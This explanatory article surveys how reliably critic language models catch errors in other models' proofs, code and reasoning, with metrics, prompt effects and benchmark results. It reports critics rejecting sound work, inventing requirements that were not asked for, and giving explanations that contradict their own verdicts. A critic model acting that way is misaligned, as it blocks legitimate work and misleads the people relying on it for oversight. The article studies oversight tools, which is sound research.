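# Can AI critics reliably catch errors in another model's reasoning?

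## What a critic model does and how its reliability is measured

A critic model is a language model that reads a solution written by another model, the solver, and reports what is wrong with it. The solution can be a proof, a computer program, a diagnosis or any other work that depends on a chain of reasoning. The critic's written description of the errors is its critique, and its judgement of whether the solution is sound or flawed is its verdict. Developers use critics to filter answers and to train better solvers. Critics are also part of proposals for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to evaluate.

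### Why oversight might run through criticism

Critic models are meant to make it easier for people to find errors in another model's work. Someone who reviews a large code base will miss subtle bugs, whoever wrote it. If a second model points to a suspicious line, the reviewer has the much smaller job of deciding whether that line is really a bug. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* uses this example. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) calls it a key assumption that evaluating the assistance is simpler than evaluating the original work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), on a critic for code, gives a related premise, that people can usually judge an AI's output faster than they could produce an ideal one. That premise alone would not be enough, because judging a program can be easier than writing it and still be too hard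 for the reviewer. A critic helps that reviewer only if checking a reported bug is easier than judging the whole program.

Readers can check a flaw that a critic reports. When a critic passes a flawed solution, however, they have no particular line to check and no easy way to discover the missed error.

For a critique to do any good, the critic has to notice that something is wrong, find the place, and give the true reason, and then a person or a model has to act on it well. The chain can break at any point:

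- The critic reads a fluent but invalid step and lets it through.
- The critic gets a different answer of its own, concludes that the solution must be wrong, and blames a step that is fine.
- The critic picks the right step but gives a false reason, which sends the repair in the wrong direction.
- The reader dismisses a valid criticism or believes an invented one. A solver told to revise may spoil a correct solution, so revision can lower accuracy as well as raise it.

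The last two failures make each other worse because, as Saunders and colleagues warned, a misleading critique of good work may look just like a good critique of poor work.

### One wrong solution and three critiques

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 step-by-step solutions to maths problems and had experts mark the earliest error in each. One problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model, reasoned roughly as follows.

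1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
2. Since 568 − 360 = 208, cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°, and n = 28.

The answer should be 152. Steps 1 and 2 are fine. Step 3 contains the first error, because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ.

A correct critique names step 3 and gives that reason. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, produced one. It tested the solver's identity at 30° and found that cos 30° is √3/2 while cos 150° is −√3/2. A reader with a calculator can confirm this in seconds without knowing how to solve the problem, and critique-based oversight depends on that advantage.

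Now suppose a critic wrote, "The solution leans on trigonometric identities without justifying them, and the final answer should be rechecked." This critique is vacuous because it would fit almost any trigonometry homework and the reader still has to find the error alone, even though nothing in it is false.

A third critic might object that step 2 is wrong because cosine repeats every 180°. This is spurious criticism, a report of an error that does not exist. A solver that followed this criticism would subtract 180 from 568 three times, get 28 again, and return the same wrong answer with worse reasoning.

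All three critiques come with the verdict "flawed", and the verdict is correct. A test that scored verdicts alone would give all three critics full marks. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, therefore scored two things separately: whether a model's verdict matched the experts' label, and whether the error it described was the one the experts had found. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o gave verdicts about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, then fell behind both when it had to say what the error was. (Another language model decided whether two descriptions named the same error, so the second score carries some error of its own.)

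### Recall, false alarms and the scores built from them

Recall is the share of flawed solutions that the critic flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound solutions that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that point to real errors. Strictly, the spurious critique above should count against precision even though the solution was flawed, but many tests count any flag on a flawed solution as a success.

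People ask for recall first, but recall alone can't show that a critic is reliable, because a critic that flags everything has a recall of 100%. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models on a simpler checking job, telling real bibliographic references from fabricated ones, and found that some small open models achieved high recall by flagging more than 95% of all entries. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) reports a milder case, in which a reviewing model had near-perfect recall for structural defects in diagrams of arguments but also objected to almost one in ten correct diagrams. The model sometimes gave different verdicts on identical inputs too. Neither recall nor the false-alarm rate reveals this inconsistency, since both are averages.

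Two summary scores combine the two kinds of mistake. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of sound solutions passed, and 0.5 is chance level. The F1 score used in step-level tests is the harmonic mean of the same two numbers: F1 = 2ab / (a + b), where a is accuracy on flawed solutions and b is accuracy on sound ones. The harmonic mean stays near the smaller number, so a critic that misses nearly all errors scores low even if it passes every sound solution. Zheng and colleagues chose it to penalise both overly critical models and models that cannot find errors.

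| Critic | Recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Catches three errors in four, with few false alarms | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Real critics can be nearly as lopsided as the rubber stamp in the second row. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) measured one small model partway through its training and found that it accepted 98.8% of correct answers but caught only 11.4% of wrong ones, averaged over five sets of maths problems. Its F1 of 20.0 reflects this imbalance better than its balanced accuracy of about 55%. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case on olympiad proofs. When asked to name the first wrong step, Llama-3.3-70B scored 49.4 on balanced accuracy and 2.5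 on F1. Those two figures imply that it passed about 98% of the sound solutions and found the error in about 1% of the flawed ones.

Elsewhere in machine learning, F1 means the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and Kim and colleagues use it in that sense. Pandit and colleagues call the step-level version "Balanced F1" to distinguish it. The two scores are not comparable, and ordinary F1 changes with the share of flawed items in the test.

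In localization, the critic must identify the step where the first error occurs, as well as judge whether the solution is correct. In Zheng and colleagues' test, the critic returns the number of that step, or −1 if every step is correct. They ask for the first error because it is unclear how to judge the steps that follow it. If a solver computes x = 2 where x should be 3 and then does faultless algebra with the 2, reasonable markers can disagree about whether the algebra is right. Accuracy on flawed solutions here means correctly identifying the first wrong step, so guessing no longer scores 0.5. The olympiad solutions of Pandit and colleagues average about nine steps. A critic that tossed a coin to decide whether each solution was flawed, and picked a step at random when the coin said it was, would find the error in roughly one flawed solution in eighteen.

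Studies in which a solver revises its work also need to count how often the solver changes its answer after a critique, called uptake, and what kind of change it makes. A change from wrong to right is a repair, one from right to wrong is damage, and one from one wrong answer to another is a miscorrection.

All these measures depend on knowing which solutions are flawed. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, 16 of which had an official answer that was wrong or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, on metal fatigue, required assuming a maximum number of load cycles; the official answer used ten million, although one million is an equally standard choice. A critic that accepted a solution using one million would be wrongly counted as missing an error. Researchers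 can avoid some of these problems by inserting errors themselves, but these planted errors may differ from natural errors, which models make unprompted.

### What a flag is worth when errors are rare

Precision depends on both the critic and the set of solutions it reviews. As an example, suppose the critic in the last row of the table, with a recall of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, reviews 10,000 solutions. We generously assume that every flag on a flawed solution identifies a real error.

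| Share of solutions flawed | Flawed and flagged | Sound but flagged | Precision | Flawed share of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 3,750 | 250 | 94% | 21% |
| One in ten | 750 | 450 | 62.5% | 2.8% |
| One in a hundred | 75 | 495 | 13% | 0.3% |

The critic is the same in every row. If p is the share of flawed solutions, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, precision is pr / (pr + (1 − p)f). When errors are rare, (1 − p)f is much larger than pr, because a small fraction of the many sound solutions outnumbers a large fraction of the few flawed ones. In the bottom row, raising recall from 0.75 to 1.0 would lift precision only from 13% to 17%, while halving the false-alarm rate would lift it to 23%.

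Kim and colleagues did the same calculation with measured rates. They took 2% as a realistic share of fabricated references at a scientific conference. At that rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best precision of the independent checkers, about 16%, although it caught fewer than half of the fabrications. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of them, but it also flagged 70% of the genuine references, and fewer than one in 35 of its flags was right. Ranking by recall would put DeepSeek first, even though Gemini is the better choice for anyone with little time to check flags. Their data concern references, not reasoning, but the calculation is the same for any subject.

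Plain accuracy is also misleading when errors are rare. If one solution in a hundred is flawed, the critic in the table gives the right verdict 94.8% of the time, while a critic that passed everything would be right 99% of the time. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) correct for this in *The Future of Facts* by subtracting the score a checker would get by always giving the more common verdict. If one candidate answer in ten is wrong, a checker must be more than 90% accurate to score above zero. This correction undervalues a cautious critic when a missed error does far more harm than an unnecessary check, but it does show when a high score comes from the mix of cases rather than the critic's ability to tell them apart.

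Test designers often include about as many sound solutions as flawed ones, which works well for estimating recall and false alarms. Precision measured on such a test does not carry over to a setting where a strong solver is nearly always right, because more of the critic's flags there would be false alarms. On very hard problems, the main risk is that the solutions a critic passes are flawed. Pandit and colleagues had experts mark 72 olympiad solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, and only four were correct throughout. On such a set, the critic in the table would raise very few false alarms, but about four-fifths of the solutions it passed would be flawed.

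### Is checking easier than solving?

Much of the optimism about critics comes from the expectation that verification is easier than generation. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the examples of Sudoku, which takes many trials to solve but almost no effort to check, and a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write although anyone can quickly see whether it works. The formal version in computer science concerns NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Under the widely held conjecture that P ≠ NP, some of these problems cannot be solved quickly.

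*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to language models by treating reasoning as a graph, in which each node is an intermediate conclusion and each arrow is a valid inference. The solver must find a path from the premises to the goal, while the critic only has to check the arrows in a finished path. If a path has ten steps with three plausible moves at each, the solver has 3^10, or 59,049, possible paths to choose from, and the critic has ten arrows to check.

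Checking a proof step by step assumes that a critic can tell whether each step is valid by reading it. This is nearly true for proofs in a formal language, but ordinary written reasoning often leaves premises unstated, cites theorems without their conditions and skips cases. Pandit and colleagues describe a proof in which Claude Sonnet 4 split an olympiad problem into cases and left one out. The critic, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step, but human markers did not. Every line in such a proof can be true, so to catch the gap, a critic has to work out the full list of cases itself, which is already part of solving the problem.

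People have the same difficulty. The annotators that Zheng and colleagues recruited had doctoral-level training in mathematics and only had to find errors, yet they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, and their work became slower and worse. The researchers eventually gave them reference solutions. Models seem to benefit from the same help. On the science questions used by Recchia and colleagues, the best answer-blind critic (one working without a reference answer) identified the experts' error in 69% of flawed solutions, while o3 identified it in 79% when given the correct solution. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the correct solution helped.

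Few studies directly compare how well models check solutions with how well they solve problems. Pandit and colleagues asked three models to mark their own olympiad solutions step by step. For nearly every problem, the share of steps a model marked correctly exceeded the share it had written correctly, which the researchers found somewhat encouraging. But this is a low standard, because a critic that accepts every step agrees with the human markers exactly as often as the solver was right, and so matches the solver's score without checking anything. In the same study, the weakest critics did accept nearly every step, and the ranking of the critics roughly followed their ability to solve hard problems. The researchers suggest that checking may require a certain level of solving ability.

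Models can also be better at producing a correct answer than at checking one. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models could recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. After the researchers changed the facts and trained the models on the new versions, the models gave the new answer to open questions but accepted both the new and old answers when asked to check them. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this factual kind of gap from a computational kind, to which the P ≠ NP intuition applies, and an aesthetic kind, where people recognise fine prose that they could not write. Criticising an informal argument involves all three, since the critic has to recall a lemma, follow a derivation and judge whether a justification is good enough. Researchers therefore have to measure whether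 checking is easier than producing, and by how much, for each kind of work. Saunders and colleagues allowed that for some tasks it may not be easier at all. For example, judging a plan for dealing with climate change may require settling economic questions that are no easier than making the plan.

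## How critics are prompted, and how the prompt changes the verdict

Many critics are general-purpose chat models prompted with instructions on how suspicious to be and what to count as an error. The same model can have very different error rates under two reasonable sets of instructions.

### What a critic prompt contains

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts used for criticising solutions to knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which everyone either always tells the truth or always lies and the solver has to work out who is which. The prompt gives the model the role of a critic, then lists what to check, such as whether the deductions are valid and whether the solution covers every case. The problem and the solution follow. The critic has to end with one of two fixed lines, declaring the solution correct or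 incorrect, so that a program can collect the verdicts.

Other prompts give the critic a much harsher role. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) includes twelve prompts for criticising olympiad proofs. One just asks for a careful analysis. "Strict Grader" tells the model to act as a grader who "pretends not to know much math" and wants a justification for every non-trivial claim. "Extreme Skeptic" tells the critic to treat "incorrect" as the default verdict and to give that verdict if it has any doubt about any step.

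*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more forgiving standard. The critic must pass a proof whose only faults are minor and easy to fix, and fail one with a critical error. A proof with a small slip that the solver later corrects would pass under this prompt and probably fail under Extreme Skeptic, even if both critics understood it perfectly. Some disagreement between critics therefore comes from the standards they are given rather than from the mathematics.

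Prompts also differ in how much of the problem the critic may solve. Some templates cast the solver as a student and the critic as a teacher, who must neither solve the problem nor give away the answer. This keeps the critique focused on the solver's work and prevents the solver from improving its answer by copying the critic's. It may also reduce recall when finding an error, such as a missing case, requires solving part of the problem.

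Strict Grader has a narrower rule, which bans the critic from filling gaps in the proof. Naik and colleagues had seen GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, invent a missing justification and then pass the proof that lacked it. Their "Proof Repair" prompt uses the same tendency by telling the critic to try to repair the proof, and to fail the proof if it finds concrete changes that are needed.

The order in which the prompt asks for the analysis and the verdict also matters. Qi and colleagues ask for the analysis first and the verdict last, while Huang and colleagues ask for the verdict first and then a short description of the worst error. If a model does no reasoning before it replies, an explanation written after the verdict can't improve the verdict.

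### The first error or an overall verdict

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues instructed the critic to go through the solution paragraph by paragraph and give the number of the first one with an error. In their puzzle prompt, Qi and colleagues asked only for a verdict on the whole solution, which a critic can get right even if it finds fault with the wrong step.

Working step by step can also make a critic harsher. Naik and colleagues gave six models the same proofs under three published prompts: an open-ended one, one with a marking scheme, and a strict one that required step-by-step evaluation. Under the strict prompt, most models caught nearly all the flawed proofs but rejected so many sound ones that balanced accuracy dropped, by as much as 27.3% for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. The researchers suggest that a critic working line by line may overlook how the wider structure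 of a proof resolves an apparent problem. The three prompts differ in other ways, though, so the step-by-step format may not be the only cause. Close reading helped in a study by Huang and colleagues, where critics examined small pieces of a proof but also saw the full proof and were told to let minor slips pass.

### Prompts for the solver's revision

A critic prompt often comes with a second prompt, which contains the solver's old solution, the critique, and an instruction to write a new solution. Qi and colleagues instruct the solver to make the solution correct and to "address all the issues raised by the critic". In the teacher-and-student templates, the solver has to write an improved version that fixes the errors the teacher identified.

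Both wordings assume that the critique is right, and neither invites the solver to reject a mistaken criticism of a sound solution. When Qi and colleagues put 100 puzzle answers by Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, through one round of revision, 27 of the 41 wrong answers became right and 12 of the 59 right answers became wrong. They did not report how many of those 12 followed from a mistaken criticism, so the wording of the revision prompt may be only part of the cause.

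### Asking a code critic for reasons and repairs

Developers often want a critic to explain why code is wrong and how to fix it, and it seems natural that having to explain would also make the critic more careful. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested this on more than 700 short Python tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task came with a correct program and a buggy one. The critic saw a description of what the program should do and one of the two versions, and had to say, without running the code, whether it met the description.

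The researchers compared three prompts:

- **Verdict only:** answer yes or no.
- **Verdict and reason:** answer yes or no, then explain briefly.
- **Verdict, reason and fix:** answer yes or no and, if the answer is no, explain the fault and correct the code.

The table gives the percentage of programs that each critic misjudged under these prompts, in that order.

| Critic | HumanEval: correct code rejected | HumanEval: buggy code accepted | MBPP: correct code rejected | MBPP: buggy code accepted |
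|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 → 59 → 73 | 2 → 0 → 0 | 36 → 74 → 88 | 4 → 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26 → 34 → 36 | 2 → 1 → 1 | 59 → 56 → 62 | 7 → 7 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26 → 23 → 34 | 9 → 7 → 5 | 35 → 35 → 40 | 10 → 11 → 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 → 87 → 84 | 17 → 7 → 6 | 75 → 92 → 88 | 4 → 0 → 2 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 36 → 31 → 49 | 7 → 15 → 5 | 61 → 48 → 74 | 5 → 7 → 4 |

All five critics rejected more correct code under the longest prompt than under the shortest, on QuixBugs as well as on the two collections shown. They usually accepted fewer buggy programs, but not by enough to make up for the additional correct ones they rejected. On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs when it gave only a verdict and almost none under the longest prompt, while the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451. Its balanced accuracy fell from 80% to 56%, not far above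 chance.

Jin and Chen conclude that more detailed prompts lead to more misjudgement. Their figures support this better for prompts that ask the model to fix the code than for prompts that only ask it to explain. Asking only for an explanation made GPT-4o and Llama reject correct code far more often, but it hardly affected Gemini, and Mistral rejected correct code less often on all three collections.

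Jin and Chen think that asking for a repair biases the model towards finding fault, even though the verdict comes before the repair. The longest prompt also requires two more steps after a "no" but none after a "yes". Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, found a hint that this imbalance matters. When they told an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, that it would repair a maths solution only if it reported an error, its false alarm rate was about 3 percentage points higher than when they told it that it would repair the solution in any case. They also point out that Jin and Chen changed the format of the reply along with the request for a fix, so Jin and Chen's experiment cannot separate the two effects.

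Jin and Chen sorted the reasons the critics gave for 4,190 rejections of correct code. In 48%, the critic claimed the logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, it relied on a requirement that was not in the description. In 13% it was mistaken about boundary cases, and in 12% it misread the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

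The five models are now old, but *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that newer models also invent requirements. GPT-5.4, for example, often turned optional conditions into requirements when it checked coding work.

Jin and Chen also tried to keep critics from rejecting correct programs. Whenever a critic rejected a program and offered a fix, they ran both versions on tests, and overruled the critic if the original passed and the fix had changed nothing or broken something. Averaged over the five models, the share of correct MBPP programs rejected fell from 69% to 29%, with little increase in buggy programs accepted. Some of this gain comes from the benchmark's own tests, which already separate most correct programs from buggy ones, so a team with tests that good would have less need of a critic.

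### Combining several critiques

A developer who distrusts a single verdict can ask for several and combine them. Suppose a proof contains a subtle error, and each pass by the critic has an independent 30% chance of noticing it. A majority vote over five passes would catch the error only 16% of the time, which is worse than a single pass. Pessimistic verification, which rejects the proof if any pass reports an error, would catch it 83% of the time. However, it would also reject a correct proof after a single false alarm.

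Huang and colleagues found that majority voting over repeated passes made almost no difference on olympiad proofs, while the pessimistic rule kept improving as they added passes. They tried three versions of it:

- **Simple:** the critic reads the whole proof several times.
- **Vertical:** the critic checks one short chunk at a time, with the full proof as context.
- **Progressive:** the critic checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first round that finds an error.

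On 1,000 graded proofs, using up to seven progressive checks raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 82%, but it also raised the share of sound proofs it wrongly flagged from 8% to 15%. If half the proofs were flawed, the share of its flags that were correct would fall from about 89% to 84%. Reading the whole proof twelve times gave a slightly higher F1 than progressive checking (0.87 against 0.85) but cost five times as much.

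These passes were far from independent. Repeated passes by one model evidently tend to agree on which sound proofs to accept, so the pessimistic rule rejects far fewer of them than it would if the passes were independent. With twelve independent passes, each with an 8% chance of rejecting a sound proof, the rule would reject more than 60% of sound proofs, and F1 could not exceed about 0.55.

The safety of the pessimistic rule also depends on the critic. Huang and colleagues read a sample of the proofs that human graders had marked as sound but the AI critics had rejected. Of the 20 proofs sampled for GPT-5, 9 had a critical error that the graders had missed, 9 had a minor fault, and 2 had been rejected for nonsensical reasons. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller open model, 18 of 20 criticisms were nonsense. The researchers were judging their own method, but a gap this wide suggests that the rule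 suits strong critics much better than weak ones.

Another option is to combine different models. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three cheap open models grade 1,000 olympiad proofs using a reference solution. He compared a majority vote with a unanimity rule, under which a single rejection fails the proof. The unanimity rule is the pessimistic rule applied to different models. Grayzel reports precision and recall for the proofs that pass, but the table restates his results for the proofs that the critics flag.

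| What it takes to flag a proof | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision of flags | Agreement with human graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B rejects it | 72% | 5% | 97% | 80% |
| GPT-OSS-120B rejects it | 82% | 11% | 93% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash rejects it | 90% | 19% | 90% | 87% |
| At least two of the three reject it | 84% | 9% | 95% | 86% |
| Any of the three rejects it | 93% | 22% | 89% | 88% |

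Requiring unanimity instead of a majority vote raised the share of passing proofs that were sound from 74% to 86%, but lowered the share of sound proofs that passed from 91% to 78%. Grayzel predicted that unanimity would agree best with human graders on 600 proofs he had set aside, but it only tied with majority vote. The same trade-off appeared on those proofs and on a separate benchmark, where unanimity rejected 41% of the sound proofs and majority vote rejected 18%. The choice between the rules therefore depends on whether it is worse to miss an error or to reject a sound proof.

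Naik and colleagues combined different prompts and used an acceptance threshold between these two rules. Their system makes twelve calls to one model, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised prompts, such as one that checks whether the proof uses theorems properly. It accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it. On one set of olympiad proofs, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%. The system accepted fewer flawed proofs and also rejected fewer correct ones.

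### What a change of wording can and cannot do

A critic that becomes stricter and a critic that becomes better at its job will both catch more errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) separates the two with a pair of measures from signal detection theory. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the critic tells flawed work from sound work. The criterion, written c, measures how much evidence of a problem it needs before it rejects, and a lower c means a readier rejection. If r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, then

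d′ = z(r) − z(f) and c = −½ [z(r) + z(f)].

By these formulas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a d′ of 1.29 on Jin and Chen's MBPP figures under both the shortest and the longest prompt, while its c went from −0.86 to −0.96. Under the longest prompt, it was more likely to reject code but no better at telling good code from bad. Gemini's d′ also barely changed, and Llama's fell from 1.14 to 0.89.

Sometimes a small change is enough to move the criterion. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that a strict instruction raised the false-alarm rate of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on maths solutions by 12 percentage points, and that a plain restatement of the task raised it by 7. Three of their models also became more lenient when the conversation already contained a finished review and repair of some other solution. False alarms fell by 3 to 12 points, compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, and the researchers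 detected no gain in sensitivity. (Their test would have missed a small one, and two other models that they had screened out did not become more lenient.)

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that telling a critic a fault is present sways it much more than asking it to check for one. On four of five datasets, false claims of failure also turned more correct verdicts into wrong ones than false claims of success did. The prompt "find the error in this solution" implies that an error exists, so it may lead a critic to report one even when the solution is correct.

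Still, some prompts do improve sensitivity. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested critics on chains of reasoning with known faults. With a generic prompt, critics caught only 31% of omitted steps. With a prompt that listed the kinds of error to look for, they caught 79%, with no more false alarms on clean chains. Critics told to look specifically for omissions caught 90%, but false alarms rose from 20% to 50% and the critics got worse at spotting contradictions and invented facts. Listing kinds of error helps with those the prompt's writer has thought of, but it is less clear what to list when critics are supposed to find mistakes that people have not anticipated.

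Better prompting can sometimes make up for a weaker model. Using a twelve-call system from Naik and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B checked proofs about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier model. Rewording a single prompt can do much less. Qi and colleagues tested two models with four prompts on 60 puzzle solutions, and the smaller model, Gemma 4B, stayed between 53% and 60% accuracy with all four. Gemma 27B ranged from 68% to 90%, and did worst with the prompt written specially for these puzzles.

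Longer prompts have not reliably produced better explanations. When the critics in Jin and Chen's study rejected a buggy program under the longest prompt, their explanation matched the recorded type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the collection. This measure is rather harsh. One critique counted as a mismatch because it described the fault as missing logic, although it correctly noted that a loop stopped at 12 instead of 0.

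Explanations that contradict their own verdict are a more serious problem. Jin and Chen found 61 of these from GPT-4o, nearly all of which gave a "no" and then explained why the code was fine. They found 147 from Gemini, most of which gave a "yes" and then described an alleged fault. A system that reads only the fixed verdict line would not detect any of these contradictions.

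## Tests on solutions whose errors experts have marked

The most direct way to measure a critic is to have experts mark the errors in a set of solutions, then compare the critic's report with their marks. The main tests produce these marks in different ways, so the same score can mean different things on different tests.

### How researchers make the labels

For ProcessBench, released in December 2024, Zheng and colleagues took problems from four existing collections: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both up to olympiad level). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, and the researchers sampled equal numbers with right and wrong final answers. They had another model divide every solution into steps of similar size, because some models write one line per paragraph and others put much of the argument in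 one.

Three experts with doctoral-level training looked for the first error in each solution. If they disagreed about where it was, or whether there was one, the researchers added a fourth expert and then a fifth, and kept the solution only if three of them gave the same answer. They discarded about 30% of the solutions during marking. Among the error-free solutions that remained, the first three experts had agreed on 96% for GSM8K, which tests school arithmetic, and 80% for Omni-MATH. For flawed solutions the figures were 67% and 48%, so the experts often disagreed even on school arithmetic.

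Checking only the final answers would have missed errors in the reasoning. Among solutions that ended in the right answer, the experts found an error in 3.5% on GSM8K and 52% on Omni-MATH.

For Hard2Verify (October 2025), Pandit and colleagues settled disagreements through repeated review instead of a vote. One annotator marked every step of a solution, and three further rounds of review followed. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They had the official solutions and could use software, including language models. Marking one solution still took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took about an hour.

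Researchers can also create a flawed solution by damaging a correct one. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) picked a target grade for each solution, then damaged the parts of the official proof that the marking scheme ties to the missing points. Labelling is easier because they know which errors they planted, but a damaged official proof may not read much like a model's own failed attempt.

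### From school arithmetic to olympiad problems

The table shows how often each critic correctly identified the first wrong step in a flawed solution, and how often it reported an error in a solution that had none. Both figures are percentages from the original ProcessBench results of December 2024.

| Critic | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 89 / 2 | 84 / 5 | 80 / 4 | 75 / 8 | 87.9 |
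| QwQ-32B-Preview | 82 / 5 | 78 / 21 | 61 / 45 | 56 / 32 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 70 / 9 | 54 / 23 | 46 / 42 | 45 / 34 | 61.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 73 / 3 | 43 / 5 | 31 / 6 | 28 / 10 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 / 94 | 42 / 97 | 32 / 99 | 32 / 99 | 5.1 |

All five critics found fewer errors on the olympiad collections than on school arithmetic. Llama-3.3-70B rarely rejected error-free solutions but missed more errors as the problems got harder. GPT-4o also missed more errors, and it reported more that weren't there, rejecting 42% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions. Llama-3.1-8B reported an error in almost every solution, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model of about the same size, passed nearly every error-free solution and found 1% to 8% of first errors.

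Zheng and colleagues described QwQ as competitive with GPT-4o, but they scored QwQ and the other open models by majority vote over eight answers and GPT-4o on a single answer. When QwQ also gave one answer, always choosing the most probable next word, its average F1 was only about 49.

The researchers also tested process reward models (PRMs), which score each step instead of writing a critique. The first step to score below a threshold counts as the reported error. Most published PRMs did badly, and Math-Shepherd, a well-known one, averaged 31.5. Its training labels were based on estimates of how often a solver would reach the right final answer by continuing from a given step. This is an unreliable measure of whether the step is valid, particularly on hard problems, where solvers often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on steps labelled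 by people averaged 56.5, although it started from a model with only 7 billion parameters.

PRMs have improved since. In October 2025 Pandit and colleagues reported a ProcessBench score of 78.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, still below o1-mini's score from ten months earlier. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (May 2026), Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues trained a PRM without any labels. They wrote a plus sign after each step before a supposed error and a minus sign after the error, then measured the probability a language model assigned to those signs. They put several solutions in each prompt so that earlier ones could serve as examples for later ones. They then trained the PRM to choose the error positions whose signs were most probable. They reported scores up to 15 points higher than the same base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, achieved when it judged each solution separately. The largest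 gains were on the two olympiad collections.

### Olympiad answers by frontier models

The models that wrote ProcessBench's solutions were fairly weak by later standards. Hard2Verify instead used solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. After filtering, 200 solutions remained, with 1,860 steps in total. Based on the reported percentages, 42 solutions were correct throughout and 158 contained errors.

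Pandit and colleagues labelled every step and counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, even if its own working was correct. This rule follows olympiad marking, where one error can invalidate a proof, but it also gives some mistakes more weight in the score. The flawed solutions contain 780 wrong steps, about five each, and some are wrong only because they rely on an earlier mistake. A critic that catches the original mistake can identify the later steps as wrong by applying the rule, but if it misses that mistake, it can lose credit for several steps at once.

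The researchers tested 29 critics and PRMs. The table shows results for some of the prompted critics, in per cent.

| Critic | Wrong steps caught | Right steps flagged | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | First error named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79 | 6 | 94 | 14 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 12 | 91 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62 | 5 | 80 | 12 | 49 |
| o3 | 62 | 5 | 76 | 10 | 47 |
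| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 3 | 59 | 2 | 26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 1 |

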